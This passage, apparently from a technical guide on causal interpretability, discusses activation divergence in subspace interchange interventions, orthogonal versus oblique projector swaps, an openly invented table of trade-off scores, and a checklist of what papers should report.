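| Behaviour only | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Natural activations only | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The difference in IIA is too small to matter, but the EMD fell by more than three quarters. The alignments trained on natural activations also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, each 0.1 increase in EMD was associated with a drop of about 3.4 points in transfer accuracy, and EMD explained 73% of the variance. This regression is suggestive but not conclusive, because the runs mixed three kinds of training loss, which affect both EMD and accuracy. The errors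 are also far from normally distributed, so a few poor runs may have a large influence.

The method also needs natural examples of the desired combination. In the price task, such examples were rare in the original data, so the researchers had to generate new inputs. For combinations that never occur, h_CL doesn't exist. Grant and colleagues also caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the divergence is smaller.

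### What divergence implies for orthogonal and oblique swaps

The argument about coordinates also applies to any single projector P. Swapping the component Ph between natural activations always produces a natural activation if and only if every Ph that occurs can occur together with every remainder (I − P)h that occurs. This condition can hold or fail whether or not P is orthogonal.

In the example with directions 60° apart, let both variables range independently from −1 to 1. The natural activations then fill a parallelogram with sides parallel to u₁ and u₂. An oblique swap that replaces only x₁ always stays inside this parallelogram, but an orthogonal swap along u₁ can leave it. For example, if the base has values (1, −1) and the source has (1, 1), x₁ should stay at 1, but the orthogonal swap raises it to 2. If the natural activations instead filled a rectangle with sides parallel and perpendicular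 to u₁, the orthogonal swap would always stay inside and the oblique swap could leave.

Even a correct oblique swap can produce a combination of values that the network rarely encounters. In that case, the patched activation will diverge from typical activations even though the projector is correct. The experimenter should compare the patched activation with natural activations that have the intended values, or state that none exist.

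### A trade-off with invented scores

The following scores are invented. They describe four swaps at one site in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and all values except the rank are percentages:

| Swap | Rank | Target takes the source's value | Other variables keep their base values | Average | Target moves under the complement swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 97 | 49.5 | 97 |
| Low rank | 4 | 84 | 93 | 88.5 | 11 |
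| High rank | 512 | 95 | 61 | 78 | 3 |
| Whole activation | 4,096 | 97 | 8 | 52.5 | 2 |

The high-rank swap beats the low-rank swap by 11 points on target accuracy, so it would look better in a paper that reported only that measure. It also does better on the complement test. But it changes other variables in 39% of cases, compared with 7% for the low-rank swap.

The low-rank subspace is the better candidate for the variable, although it's probably incomplete, because swapping its complement still changes the target in 11% of cases. A next step would be to train ranks between 4 and 512 and see whether target accuracy rises before isolation falls. The rows at the two extremes, a swap that changes nothing and one that replaces everything, have almost the same average, so the average should be reported with its components.

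### What a paper should report

The result depends on the choice of test pairs. Mueller and colleagues fix the source for every base in MIB because changing how the sources are built can change what the experiment measures. For instance, if the source replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the correct name over a random name rather than over the other name in the sentence. They also keep a private test set, which for the name task contains names and objects absent from the public training and test data.

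Training labels and filters can change which method looks better. Muratore and Mathis compared a subspace trained on the model's own answer probabilities with one trained on correct answers to science questions. On 111 pairs whose source question the model answered wrongly, the swap transferred the model's answer in 85.9% of cases with the first subspace and 72.1% with the second. The benchmark's score uses only correctly answered prompts and compares the output with the correct counterfactual answer. On that score, the first subspace reached 70.03% and the second 71.45%, reversing the order.

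Small differences also need repeated runs. Muratore and Mathis used one seed for each of their main benchmark scores. They ran three seeds at only one site, where the spread was ±0.9 points, about as much as one test pair adds to the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained from three starting points at the last layer. When computing confidence intervals, they treated each pair and its reversed version as one unit because the two aren't independent.

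| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Site | Model, layer, component and token positions in both base and source, with the number of sites searched |
| Rank | The rank used, how it was chosen, and the full curve if several were tried |
| Range | The write directions, or the projector itself |
| Kernel | The read directions, the smallest angle between range and kernel, and the numerical error in P² = P |
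| Basis source | Whether the directions come from neurons, principal components, class means, probes, an autoencoder or training on outputs, and the data used |
| Training objective | The loss, the labels, any isolation term or penalty, and the rule for stopping |
| Held-out pairs | Their number, what is new in them, which variables differ, and any filter for correct answers |
| Seeds | Scores for every run, with intervals, and the overlap between the learned subspaces |
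| Controls | P = 0, whole-activation patching, random subspaces of equal rank, the complement swap, the second-variable test, the row-space test where it applies, and divergence against a natural baseline |
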